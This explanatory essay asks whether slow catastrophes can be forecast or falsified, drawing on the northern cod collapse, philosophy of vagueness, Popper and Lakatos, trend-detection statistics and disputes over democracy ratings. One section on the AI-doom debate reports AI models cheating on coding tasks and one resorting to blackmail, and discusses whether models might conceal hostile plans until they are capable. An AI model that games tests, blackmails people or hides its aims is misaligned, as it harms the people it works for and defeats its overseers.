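# Can a catastrophe with no single decisive moment be forecast or falsified?

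## What is a catastrophe with no single decisive moment?

A gradual catastrophe is a very large harm that develops over time, with no single event or date that marks it. For example, a democracy can decay over decades while its governments continue to hold elections, an ocean current can weaken, or people can lose influence over the institutions that govern them. Historians and scientists may agree afterwards that the catastrophe happened but date it a generation apart. This makes such outcomes hard to forecast, because ordinary forecasting tools are designed for events that either have or have not happened by a given day.

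The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador are a well-documented case. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* estimates that fish aged three years or more weighed a little over 2.5 million tons in the early 1960s. Mechanised offshore trawlers had arrived a few years earlier, and landings were climbing. On the Grand Banks, the main fishing ground, the yield peaked at 810,000 tons in 1968, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. Landings then fell even though the fleets were fishing harder, and by the mid-1970s only about 500,000 tons of cod remained. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* puts the loss of harvestable fish between 1962 and 1977 at 82 per cent. An international commission had been setting catch quotas since 1970, but it overestimated both the number of cod and how fast the stock grew. Limits on northern cod began in 1973, but they did not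 restrict any fleet's catch up to 1976, according to a Government of Canada research paper.

Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles on 1 January 1977. The cod stock began to rebuild, but later fell again, much further. By 1992 the spawning fish amounted to 1 per cent of their estimated peak, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. On 2 July that year the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year ban on cod fishing. The ban affected some 40,000 fishers and related workers, and the government later extended it indefinitely.

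Sources disagree about when the cod collapsed. U.S. GLOBEC places the collapse in the late 1960s, with the low point in 1975–76. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador describes a near collapse by 1977, which implies that the real one came later. The moratorium has an exact date, 2 July 1992, but that is the day of a news conference, and the number of cod barely changed from the day before to the day after. The partial recovery makes the collapse even harder to date, since someone who declared the stock finished in 1976 would have looked hasty in 1980 but far-sighted in 1992. People can agree on every tonnage figure and still give different dates, because the figures alone don't determine when the collapse happened.

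### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Writers on existential risk have argued about this more explicitly than most. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a permanent dystopia. In an essay of the same year for the United Nations' *Human Development Report*, Ord wrote that any such catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history", and set aside combinations of events that are bad only in sum. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes Ord's position to be the conventional view, and cites this passage as the main evidence in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024).

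Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger from artificial intelligence lies in abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently reduce its prospects. Under the rival accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions, none of which would look existential on its own, build up and reinforce one another. They weaken the resilience of markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a triggering event causes a collapse from which there is no recovery.

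The contrast is useful, but it doesn't fall quite where Kasirzadeh's labels suggest. In Ord's usage, "decisive" need not mean "sudden". *The Precipice* describes climate change as gradual and continuous, with a delayed onset, and contrasts it with nuclear war, which would be sudden. When Ord estimates the probability of a catastrophe whose effects come late, he dates it by the point of no return, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in a survey of the concept. The decisive moment could therefore pass unnoticed. The accumulative hypothesis also includes a specific moment. In the scenario Kasirzadeh uses to illustrate it, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and job losses lead up to a cyberattack on the power grids of three continents, which would have a specific date and probably a specific hour.

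Both hypotheses, then, describe a harm with at least one moment. It helps to distinguish the forms a slow catastrophe can take and to ask what could be dated in each.

### Three shapes of decline

The simplest form is a smooth decline, in which some quantity keeps falling without any threshold along the way. Suppose it loses 5 per cent of its remaining value every year. It will have halved after about 14 years, and it will be down to a fifth after 31 and a tenth after 45. Each of those levels is a reasonable point at which to declare a disaster, and the choice between them moves its date by up to three decades. The curve gives no reason to prefer one level over another, but once someone has chosen a level, the date on which the quantity crosses it is a matter of fact.

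Kasirzadeh's hypothesis describes a system that weakens slowly until a trigger causes its collapse. The trigger can be dated, but the weakening cannot, except by dating the many small injuries that contributed to it, and Kasirzadeh's sketch of the process includes partial recoveries along the way. The trigger's date explains rather little. Kasirzadeh compares the final transition to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, and a historian who recorded only the moment of shattering would leave out most of the causes. The same shock ten years earlier might have done little lasting damage. A forecaster has to estimate both how fragile the system is and when a large enough shock will arrive. Fragility alone doesn't determine when the system will collapse. A badly weakened system may stand for years because no such shock hits it.

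A catastrophe can also have a hidden point of no return, where the outcome becomes unavoidable at one time and visible at another, perhaps much later. Ord discusses this possibility for climate change, where people alive now might all but lock in a disaster for their descendants. One way this could happen is by crossing a tipping point, a threshold that some physical systems may have, beyond which they move to a different state and do not return when the pressure eases slightly. Observers can record when the damage shows, but they can only reconstruct when it was locked in, usually as a range of years. The answer depends on what they count as prevention. For example, a complete ban on fishing might still stop a decline that a fisheries ministry could no longer stop with quotas.

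Convergence Analysis also cites a much-quoted remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that if the world "goes off the rails", there may be no discrete point at which people agree that it has. The remark is about recognition, so it would be true both of a smooth slide with no decisive moment and of a point of no return that everybody misses.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows how deep this second difficulty goes. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* treats an existential catastrophe as a type of event, and considers defining it as one that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. If a totalitarian regime took over the whole world and looked set to last for ever, someone writing a year later would naturally call this an existential catastrophe. But if the regime fell after a few decades, then on this definition it never was one. So even when a takeover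 has a known date, it can remain uncertain for a very long time whether the catastrophe has occurred. There was similar uncertainty about the cod, on a smaller scale, because on 2 July 1992 the ban was meant to last two years.

Dating a catastrophe from its cause doesn't solve the problem, because causes can be traced back with no natural stopping place. In Greaves's example, someone helps a person across a road. The delay changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later the chain ends in a permanent dictatorship. On the definition above, helping the person across the road counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this verdict a little strange but allows that it might be right. Either way, people who ask when things went wrong are not asking for the day of the road crossing.

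Real declines can mix these shapes, and it may be impossible to tell them apart while a decline is under way. A steadily falling line on a chart could show a smooth slide, a system that a shock will soon destroy, or one that passed its last chance of rescue some years ago.

### Heaps, and why a missing boundary is not fatal

Even if nobody can say when the cod collapsed, it does not follow that "the cod collapsed", or a forecast of collapse, has no definite meaning. Thinking that it does is a tempting and very old mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces the argument to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The word "sorites" comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap".

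Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts from a million grains of sand, suitably piled, which are obviously a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, which suggests the rule that, for any number *n*, if *n* grains make a heap, then *n* − 1 grains do too. Applying this rule 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The argument also works upwards, from a single grain that is not a heap to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either. Every step looks harmless, but both conclusions are absurd. Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument has a flaw somewhere, partly because people regularly use words like "heap" without talking nonsense.

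Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning in the heap paradox goes wrong. The epistemic theory holds that there is a sharp boundary at some exact number of grains, but that nobody can know it. Degree theorists hold that "this is a heap" becomes less true as grains are removed. Supervaluationists call a statement true when it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. All three theories accept that some cases are clear, which matters more for forecasting than their disagreement. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, uses baldness as an example. Picasso was clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, and no exact number of hairs separates the two. Similarly, the cod stock had clearly not collapsed in the early 1960s and clearly had by 1992. In 1976, at a fifth of its former size and about to recover somewhat, it was a borderline case.

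An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, where the question is clear but we lack the means to answer it, from absolute ones, where the question itself is incomplete and no amount of inquiry would settle it. Slow catastrophes usually involve both. The quota-setters of the 1970s did not know how many cod there were, and better surveys would have helped them. Even with a perfect count, though, they would still have had to decide whether losing four-fifths of the stock amounted to a collapse. Someone has to choose a threshold for that. The supervaluationists' idea is useful here, because a stock that counts as collapsed under every sensible threshold has collapsed, and people don't need to agree on which threshold is right.

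### What a forecast needs

Forecasters state probabilities because words are too vague. Ord says that "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent. So he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, while stressing that this estimate is imprecise and open to revision.

Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often similar outcomes have occurred in comparable cases. If 20 of 100 fisheries under similar pressure had collapsed within fifteen years, a forecaster who knew nothing else about the next fishery would start at 20 per cent and adjust from there. Vagueness affects even this starting point, because a stricter definition of collapse might count only 5 of the 100 cases and lower it to 5 per cent. Unprecedented outcomes have no such record. Ord makes this point about existential risks, whose probabilities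 no long-run frequency can approximate.

Then somebody has to resolve the forecast, that is, decide after the fact whether the event happened, ideally under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. Only then can anyone score it. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

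A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If the event had happened, the score would have been (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Someone who says 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 every time. Because the error is squared, a forecaster who announces *p* when the true chance is *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)² on average. The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

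All of this depends on *o* being 0 or 1. Suppose a biologist in 1965 gave a 90 per cent probability to the statement "the northern cod will collapse by 1980". A judge who follows U.S. GLOBEC and dates the collapse to the late 1960s would give the forecast an excellent score of 0.01, while a judge who dates it to 1992 would give the same forecast a very poor score of 0.81.

People can forecast a gradual catastrophe if they know enough to give probabilities that follow what happens more closely than the base rate does. A forecast of one is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. A claim can meet one of these conditions without the other. "This coin will land heads on the next toss" is easy to refute, yet nobody can forecast a fair toss at better than even odds. Our biologist might have had excellent grounds in 1965 for saying "at this rate of fishing, the cod will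 collapse sooner or later", and by 1992 would have been right. But no catch figure from any year in between could have refuted the statement, because it set no deadline.

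## Can a claim of slow decline be proved wrong, and how long would it take?

The biologist's prediction that the cod would collapse "sooner or later" could be proved true but never false. The philosopher Karl Popper analysed this kind of statement in the 1930s. His example in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) is "There are white ravens". One white raven would prove this true, but nobody can prove it false, because nobody can search everywhere and at all times. The cod prediction has the same form, because it asserts only that the stock will have collapsed by some future date.

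A single collapse would refute the claim that the cod will never collapse, but no number of good years could prove it. The reverse is true of the claim that they will eventually collapse. Popper calls such statements decidable in one direction only. Each side in a dispute about a distant catastrophe can therefore demand proof from the other and feel scientific, though neither learns anything about the world by doing so. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this habit "vulgopopperianism". Häggström (2017) attributes it to two critics who treat the prospect of superintelligent AI as a mere logical possibility, and imagines an opponent who accepts that prospect until somebody shows a concrete obstacle.

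A prediction that something will happen becomes falsifiable when it includes a date. Popper points out in a later footnote that "every toss of heads is followed immediately by tails" is easy to refute, since two heads in a row will do it. A prediction can't be refuted only when the event may be "delayed beyond all bounds". "The cod will collapse by 1980" is therefore falsifiable once someone has defined "collapse", but nobody can refute it before the end of 1980. A rate is more useful than a date, because if the biologist says that the stock will lose 5 per cent a year, every annual survey counts for or against the claim.

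An explanation of the decline can help in the same way. Popper recalls that chemists could not find element 72, now called hafnium, while they knew only that it ought to exist. They found it after Niels Bohr had predicted several of its properties. A theory of why a fishery will collapse might predict changes that appear years before anyone would speak of a collapse, such as the oldest fish disappearing first or boats needing more hours at sea for each ton they land.

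### Why a single outcome cannot refute a probability

Suppose the biologist gives a 90 per cent probability to collapse by 1980, and 1980 passes without one. This counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because the forecast left a one-in-ten chance of no collapse.

Popper saw that the difficulty is general and that it threatened falsifiability as a test of science. One example is the hypothesis that a coin is fair. If it is, the chance of twenty heads in twenty tosses is about one in a million, and a run of that length should appear after about two million tosses on average. A fair coin could produce any finite record of tosses, so no such record can contradict the hypothesis. Yet physicists do abandon probability hypotheses when the data fit them very poorly, and Popper did not think they were wrong to do so.

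Popper's answer was that scientists have to adopt a rule, because logic doesn't supply one, that treats very improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. His version forbids explaining a reproducible regularity as a series of accidents. Without it, he notes, one could explain even gravity as a long coincidence in a random universe, provided that the universe lasts long enough. In an argument about decline, the rule stops a sceptic from dismissing a long, steady fall as bad luck and a pessimist from dismissing a long run of level years as good luck.

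The threshold for "very improbable" is a convention, and many statisticians set it at 5 per cent. They reject a hypothesis if results at least as extreme as the observed ones would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is true. As a result, they wrongly reject about one true hypothesis in 20.

This rule works best on repeated outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of ten unrelated events. If those forecasts are correct, the probability that five or more of the events fail to happen is about 0.16 per cent. With only one event, the probability of a failure is 10 per cent, which isn't below the conventional threshold. A unique catastrophe provides only one outcome, so testing a forecast of it requires other observations along the way.

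### Rescuing a failed forecast

Popper stresses that a prediction follows from a theory together with assumptions about the starting conditions, and that even a clear failure shows only that at least one of these is false. If the cod don't collapse by 1980, the biologist may have been wrong about how fishing affects the stock, how many fish there were in 1965, or what the fleets would do.

When a prediction fails, it is often reasonable to blame one of the assumptions behind it rather than the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of Uranus, which did not follow the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated its position and found Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasts this with Marxism, which had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that revolution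 would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, he argues, Marxists blamed counter-revolutionaries without saying which counter-revolutionary actions mattered or what to expect next.

The biologist could excuse the failed forecast by pointing out that foreign fleets left Canadian waters in 1977. That excuse can be tested, because it implies that the recovery began after the fleets left and that the decline should resume if Canadian boats take as many fish as the foreign fleets did. The biologist could also say that the sea was more resilient than expected, but that can't be tested unless the biologist explains how to measure resilience.

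The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged research programmes, which are series of theories with a common core, mainly by their history of such excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this approach as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change other assumptions. Lakatos called a programme progressive if each change leads to the prediction of a new and unexpected fact, and at least some of these predictions come true. If the changes only accommodate what people already know, the programme is degenerating.

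In Lakatos's terms, a prophet who moves the date of collapse from 1980 to 1990 and then to 2000, and predicts nothing else, has a degenerating programme. A programme is progressive if the revision also leads to new predictions that prove correct, as when a biologist moves the date to 1990 because a large generation of young fish has appeared, and correctly predicts the catches of that generation. Philip Tetlock and colleagues have since proposed scorecards for forecasters based on this idea, which is also a sensible way to judge researchers who had called Hungary an autocracy before Viktor Orbán lost the election of 2026. But Lakatos set no time limit, and a programme can degenerate for years and then recover, so the test shows which way a programme is heading but not when to give it up.

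### Are arguments about AI doom unfalsifiable?

A recent dispute about AI raises the same problem of testing a forecast before the outcome, although the catastrophe at issue is abrupt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if developers use anything like current methods to train AI systems much more powerful than people, those systems will have alien goals and kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose work their critics consider dangerous.

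They ask for a theory with testable consequences for the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. Their other complaint, which in Lakatos's terms is a charge of degeneration, is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly manner, and afterwards maintained that their views had been compatible with it all along.

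Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including models that cheated on coding tasks and one that resorted to blackmail. They say a theory of alien drives predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. Both sides accept that the incidents happened but disagree about how probable each theory made them, and neither estimates those probabilities.

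The best reply to the charge concerns what the theory predicts for weak systems. Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line response, S.K. objects that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. One reader of a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay similarly argues that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, which leaves logical argument as the only way to anticipate it.

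If that is right, well-behaved chatbots are only weak evidence for or against the theory, as is any other observation that both sides expected. A forum post about the exchange, *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, accepts that the pessimists' case is very hard to test but might still be correct. Its author suspects that people's estimates of the risk mostly reflect their prior beliefs, which is to be expected when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the theories. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore a good objection to near-certainty of doom, but it doesn't justify near-certainty of safety, because the optimists also extrapolate from systems that people can correct to systems that they may not be able to correct.

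### Comparing decline with no trend

The dispute would be easier to settle if each side said how probable the observations were on its own view. Statisticians do this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. A ratio of 1 means that the data favour neither. The ratio also tells people how far to change their minds:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

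A sceptic who puts the odds at 10 to 1 against a decline should move to 2 to 1 in favour after seeing data that are 20 times as likely if there is a decline as if there isn't. Someone who started at even odds should move to 20 to 1 in favour. Their odds still differ by a factor of ten, but both think a decline is more likely than not, and both will approach certainty if further data point the same way.

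Imagine an index on a scale from 0 to 100 that stands for the health of some institution. The pessimist says that it is falling by 1 point a year on average, and the sceptic says that it has no trend. Suppose, for now, that random shocks also move the index each year, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that these shocks persist: each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Statisticians call this a random walk. If the index has changed by *D* points after *n* years, the bell curves for the two hypotheses give

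likelihood ratio = exp(−(2*D* + *n*) / 18)

where 18 is twice the square of 3. A year in which the index drops by 4 points multiplies the ratio by 1.48, and a year in which it gains 2 multiplies it by 0.76. If it drops by exactly 1 point, as the pessimist predicted, the ratio rises by only 6 per cent. After 20 years and a fall of 20 points, the data are just three times as probable under decline as under no trend.

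People who track an index will want to check it every year, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If there is no trend, a test at the 5 per cent level will wrongly find one 5 per cent of the time when run once. An analyst who runs it after each of ten equal batches of data, and announces a trend at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about 19 per cent of the time. If the analyst keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

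The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. If there is no trend, it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, going up and down while its average stays at 1. A gambler who starts with one coin and never goes into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. So an analyst who waits for a ratio of 20 before raising the alarm has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one, however often or long they check. This guarantee holds only if they fixed both hypotheses beforehand and described the shocks correctly.

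Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, adds a lower limit at which the analyst accepts that there is no trend. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of missing a real decline, the limits are roughly 18 and 0.11. With the index above, the test takes about 43 years on average if the decline is real and 36 if there is no trend. A one-off test for a downward trend with the same error rates needs 77 years of data.

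### How long detection takes

These long waits depend on the assumption that shocks persist. The simplest common test shows how much they depend on it. An analyst estimates the slope of the index and tests whether it differs from zero at the 5 per cent level, aiming for 90 per cent power, the probability of detecting the decline if it is real.

An estimated slope counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that threshold 90 per cent of the time, the true slope must be a further 1.28 standard errors from zero, or 3.24 in total. Detecting a decline this reliably therefore takes enough years of data to shrink the standard error to the size of the true slope divided by 3.24.

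Suppose first that the index really does fall by exactly 1 point a year, and that the only noise is measurement error, which is independent from one year to the next and has a standard deviation σ of 3 points. The variance of a fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the years from their midpoint. For *n* consecutive years, that sum is *n*(*n*² − 1)/12, or roughly *n*³/12. So

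variance of the slope ≈ 12σ²/*n*³

Setting a slope of 1 equal to 3.24 standard errors gives *n*³ = 12 × 3.24² × 9, which is about 1,135. The cube root is 10.4, so the analyst needs 11 yearly readings, or about 12 if they must also estimate σ from the same data. The wait is short because *n* is cubed. Each new year adds a reading and also lengthens the period covered, which makes the slope estimate much more precise.

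Now suppose that the measurements are perfect but that the shocks persist, again with a standard deviation of 3. The best estimate of the slope is then the average yearly change, whose variance is

variance of the slope = σ²/*n*

This shrinks far more slowly. Solving 1 = 3.24 × 3/√*n* gives *n* = 3.24² × 9, or about 95 years. Some published work rounds the multiplier up to 3.3, which gives 98 years. By then an index that started at 100 would probably be close to zero.

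Many real series fall between these extremes. If the noise has the same overall standard deviation of 3, detection takes about 15 years when half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, and roughly 22 years when four-fifths does.

Environmental scientists often use a formula for detection time that Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues published in 1998. It allows for this sort of carry-over but assumes monthly data. With twelve readings a year, the 12 in the slope variance cancels, which leaves σ²/*n*³ when *n* is in years. Using the formula unchanged with yearly readings gives 4.6 years for the measurement-error example, less than half the correct figure.

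Taking more frequent readings shortens the wait when the noise is independent measurement error. It doesn't help when the index follows a random walk, because the average change depends only on the first and last values, so someone who measured the index every hour would still have to wait 95 years.

How strongly a record supports decline also depends on the noise model. Suppose 11 yearly readings fall by exactly 1 point each year. If measurement errors are independent and each hypothesis can use its best-fitting starting level, these readings are about 450 times as probable under decline as under no trend. If shocks persist, the ratio is 1.7. A pessimist and a sceptic who accept the same readings could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions if they assume different noise models.

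The record gives the analyst some help in choosing between the models. If the errors are independent, a reading that is too low is usually followed by a rise, which produces a correlation of −0.5 between one year's change and the next. In a random walk the correlation is zero. But 11 readings contain only ten changes, and a correlation estimated from ten changes has a standard error of about 0.3. The analyst would therefore often be unable to tell which model was right after 11 readings, even though one of the models implies that 11 are enough for an answer.

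### When the answer comes too late

Suppose our index reaches its point of no return in about year 30, after losing 30 points. If the only noise is independent measurement error, analysts will probably have detected the decline by year 11, leaving 19 years to debate it and act. If the shocks persist, the 90 per cent test is due 65 years after the point of no return.

An analyst could still run the test in year 30, and it would detect a real decline about 45 per cent of the time. The other 55 per cent of the time, it would miss the decline and find "no significant trend". That result is only 1.7 times as probable without a decline as with one, so it is less reassuring than officials might assume. Someone who had thought a decline twice as likely as not should still think it slightly more likely than not after seeing the result.

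An analyst who accepts weaker evidence, looking only for a fall and tolerating a 20 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing a real decline, needs about 26 years of data instead of 95. This trade-off may be reasonable when the precaution does little harm, such as a temporary cut in a fishing quota, and unreasonable when it would ruin 40,000 livelihoods. Waiting 26 years also leaves just four years to respond, and the analyst would have to know where the point of no return lies, which is often as uncertain as the trend.

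Pooling data from comparable cases can also shorten the wait. If ten similar institutions were declining at the same rate, and their shocks were unrelated, pooling would cut the 95 years to about ten. But the pooled data would test whether such institutions decline on average, and would be weaker evidence about any one of them. A shock that hit all ten together, such as a world recession, would also cancel much of the time saved.

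The claim "This index is falling by 1 point a year" is falsifiable in principle, as Popper required, from the day someone states it, because anyone can describe the readings that would count against it. Whether those readings can arrive in time depends on the noise, the rate of decline and the distance to the point of no return. With persistent shocks of the size assumed here, no one can put the claim to a conventional test while the answer would still be useful.

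## Which indicators should stand for the decline?

A statistical test can work perfectly on an index and still mislead people about an institution if the index doesn't follow the institution's health. An indicator is valid if it rises and falls with the thing it stands for. Catches of northern cod were not a valid indicator of the stock, because new trawlers could take more fish from a shrinking population. An indicator should also cover the parts of the concept that might decline, and the places and years in which they might do so. Finally, it should be free of bias, or error in a consistent direction, because averaging many readings reduces random error but not a bias that all the readings share.

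For measuring a decline, a constant bias is harmless. Bathroom scales that read two kilograms too high still show correctly how much weight someone has lost. Trouble comes when the bias changes:

change in score = true change + change in bias

People who measure a gradual political decline can use observable indicators, which researchers code from countable facts such as election results, or expert-coded indicators, which are specialists' answers to set questions. The countable facts may stay the same while a government undermines democracy in ways that nobody has thought to count. Experts can notice this, but their standards may shift over the years, and in their scores a shift in standards looks the same as a change in democracy.

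### Flat counts and falling ratings

Political scientists have argued about this choice since 2023, because the two kinds of indicator give different pictures of democracy worldwide. The best-known expert ratings come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,000 country experts. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, democracy for the average person was back at its 1978 level in 2025, and the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* reports that the number of autocracies rose from 91 to 92 and that of democracies fell from 88 to 87. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) adds that 74 per cent of people now live under autocratic rule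 and that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that require little judgment. They started with whether ruling parties lose elections, because most undemocratic acts, from banning opponents to controlling the media, are meant to prevent that. The rate at which ruling parties lose rose between 1980 and 2000 and has had no clear trend since. The winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Competitive multiparty elections have not become rarer, and constitutional limits on leaders have held steady or increased slightly. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The only clearly bad sign was the number of journalists in jail, which has risen since about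 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

Little and Meng combined 12 of these indicators into an index, which in 2020 stood almost as high as it ever had. They don't deny that democracy has declined in particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela. They claim that a major worldwide decline should be visible in election results but isn't.

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between the counts and the ratings. The first is that coder bias has changed over time. Experts have read more and more about threats to democracy, so they may notice more violations, or judge the same violations more harshly, than they did 20 years ago. The second is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts can detect but which don't show up in simple counts. Little and Meng think bias probably explains at least part of the gap. They argue that if leaders had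 become better at subtle manipulation, those leaders should be winning more elections by larger margins.

That argument assumes that governments would otherwise be about as popular as before. Unpopular governments that cheat more could lose just as often as popular ones that cheat less. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility but know of no evidence for it. The gap alone doesn't show which of their two explanations is right, because both imply flat counts and falling ratings.

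### How V-Dem keeps its raters on one scale

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as whether the government tries to censor the media, rather than how democratic a country is. It defines each possible answer in words. Five to ten experts usually answer each question about a country. They still differ in strictness, so V-Dem also has them rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases (Crasnow, 2025, *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*). All the raters read the same description, so if one gives it a 2 and another a 3, the difference must come from the raters.

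V-Dem then uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. The model gives less weight to experts whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues', and the published scores have wider margins of uncertainty where experts disagree. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), most of whom work on V-Dem, describe these safeguards in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They concede that the model would probably not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked new experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, which gives them a longer record to compare recent events with.

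Knutsen and colleagues looked in the ratings for signs that coders had grown more pessimistic. They reasoned that if every coder had, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022, rose clearly in 11, and did not change significantly in more than 100. Where it fell, freedom of expression and the treatment of civil society declined more often than the conduct of elections. Scores in different countries also have not begun to move together. These results rule out a uniform bias, but coders might still have become harsher mainly about countries in the news.

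Another of their tests is less convincing. V-Dem's experts can revise their old ratings, and Knutsen and colleagues expected that increasingly pessimistic experts would lower them. They compared the 2019 and 2023 versions of the data and found that fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had changed any score, with no tendency towards pessimism. But experts who have become stricter without noticing have no reason to revise their old scores. An artificial decline even depends on those scores staying unchanged, since experts who applied their stricter standard to every year would remove it.

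Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, compared V-Dem's coders with their peers using surveys by Bright Line Watch, which has polled political scientists at American universities since 2017. In the summer of 2023, 544 of these scholars answered questions about V-Dem, and 44 of them had coded for it. Scholars whom V-Dem had invited to code rated democracy higher than the others did in 12 of 13 countries. Scholars who had coded, or were willing to, gave higher ratings in all 13 countries than those who were unwilling.

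An earlier survey tested whether scholars who see a lot of alarming news are more pessimistic. Those who tweeted about American democracy at least once a week gave it 66 points out of 100, and those who didn't use Twitter gave it 65. The general public has consistently rated it about 10 points lower than the experts. So V-Dem does not seem to recruit unusually gloomy scholars. But Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues point out that their comparison would miss a change of mood across the whole discipline, and that their surveys started only after the supposed bias began.

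In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng welcome these tests but note that none directly checks for a bias that all coders share and that grows over time.

### An experiment on the experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. Several of them had also written the earlier defence of V-Dem, but they registered their analyses in advance, and Little and Meng commented on the design. In 2024 they attached a short survey to V-Dem's annual coding round, and 334 experts, about a fifth of those eligible, completed it.

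Of these experts, 88 per cent thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68 per cent expected it to decline over the next. Those who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about the country they knew best. Bias would produce this correlation, but so would generalising from that country to the rest of the world.

Marquardt and colleagues randomised the order of the questions to separate these possibilities. Roughly half the experts described the global trend in democracy before the trend in their own country, and the rest did the reverse. If thinking about the world makes experts more pessimistic about their own country, the group that began with the world should give their country lower ratings. All the experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, which should be unrelated to the state of democracy.

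| Trend rated (0 = substantial decline, 1 = substantial improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on democracy ratings was not statistically significant, but the effect on restaurant ratings was. Marquardt and colleagues infer that the question made experts more pessimistic, but that they did not let this affect their ratings in their own subject. However, the two effects differ by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so the question may have affected both ratings equally. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. It had only a 34 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of 0.05 in democracy ratings.

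A more basic limitation is that changing the order of questions can remind people of a belief but doesn't change whether they hold it. Nearly nine in ten of these experts believed in a global decline, whichever question came first. If that belief had been influencing their judgment for ten years, it would have done so with or without a reminder. The experiment therefore compares experts who had just thought about the global trend with experts who hadn't. It can't show how either group would have rated their countries if they had never believed in the trend. Marquardt and colleagues accept that their treatment may have been weak, and credit Meng with raising the concern.

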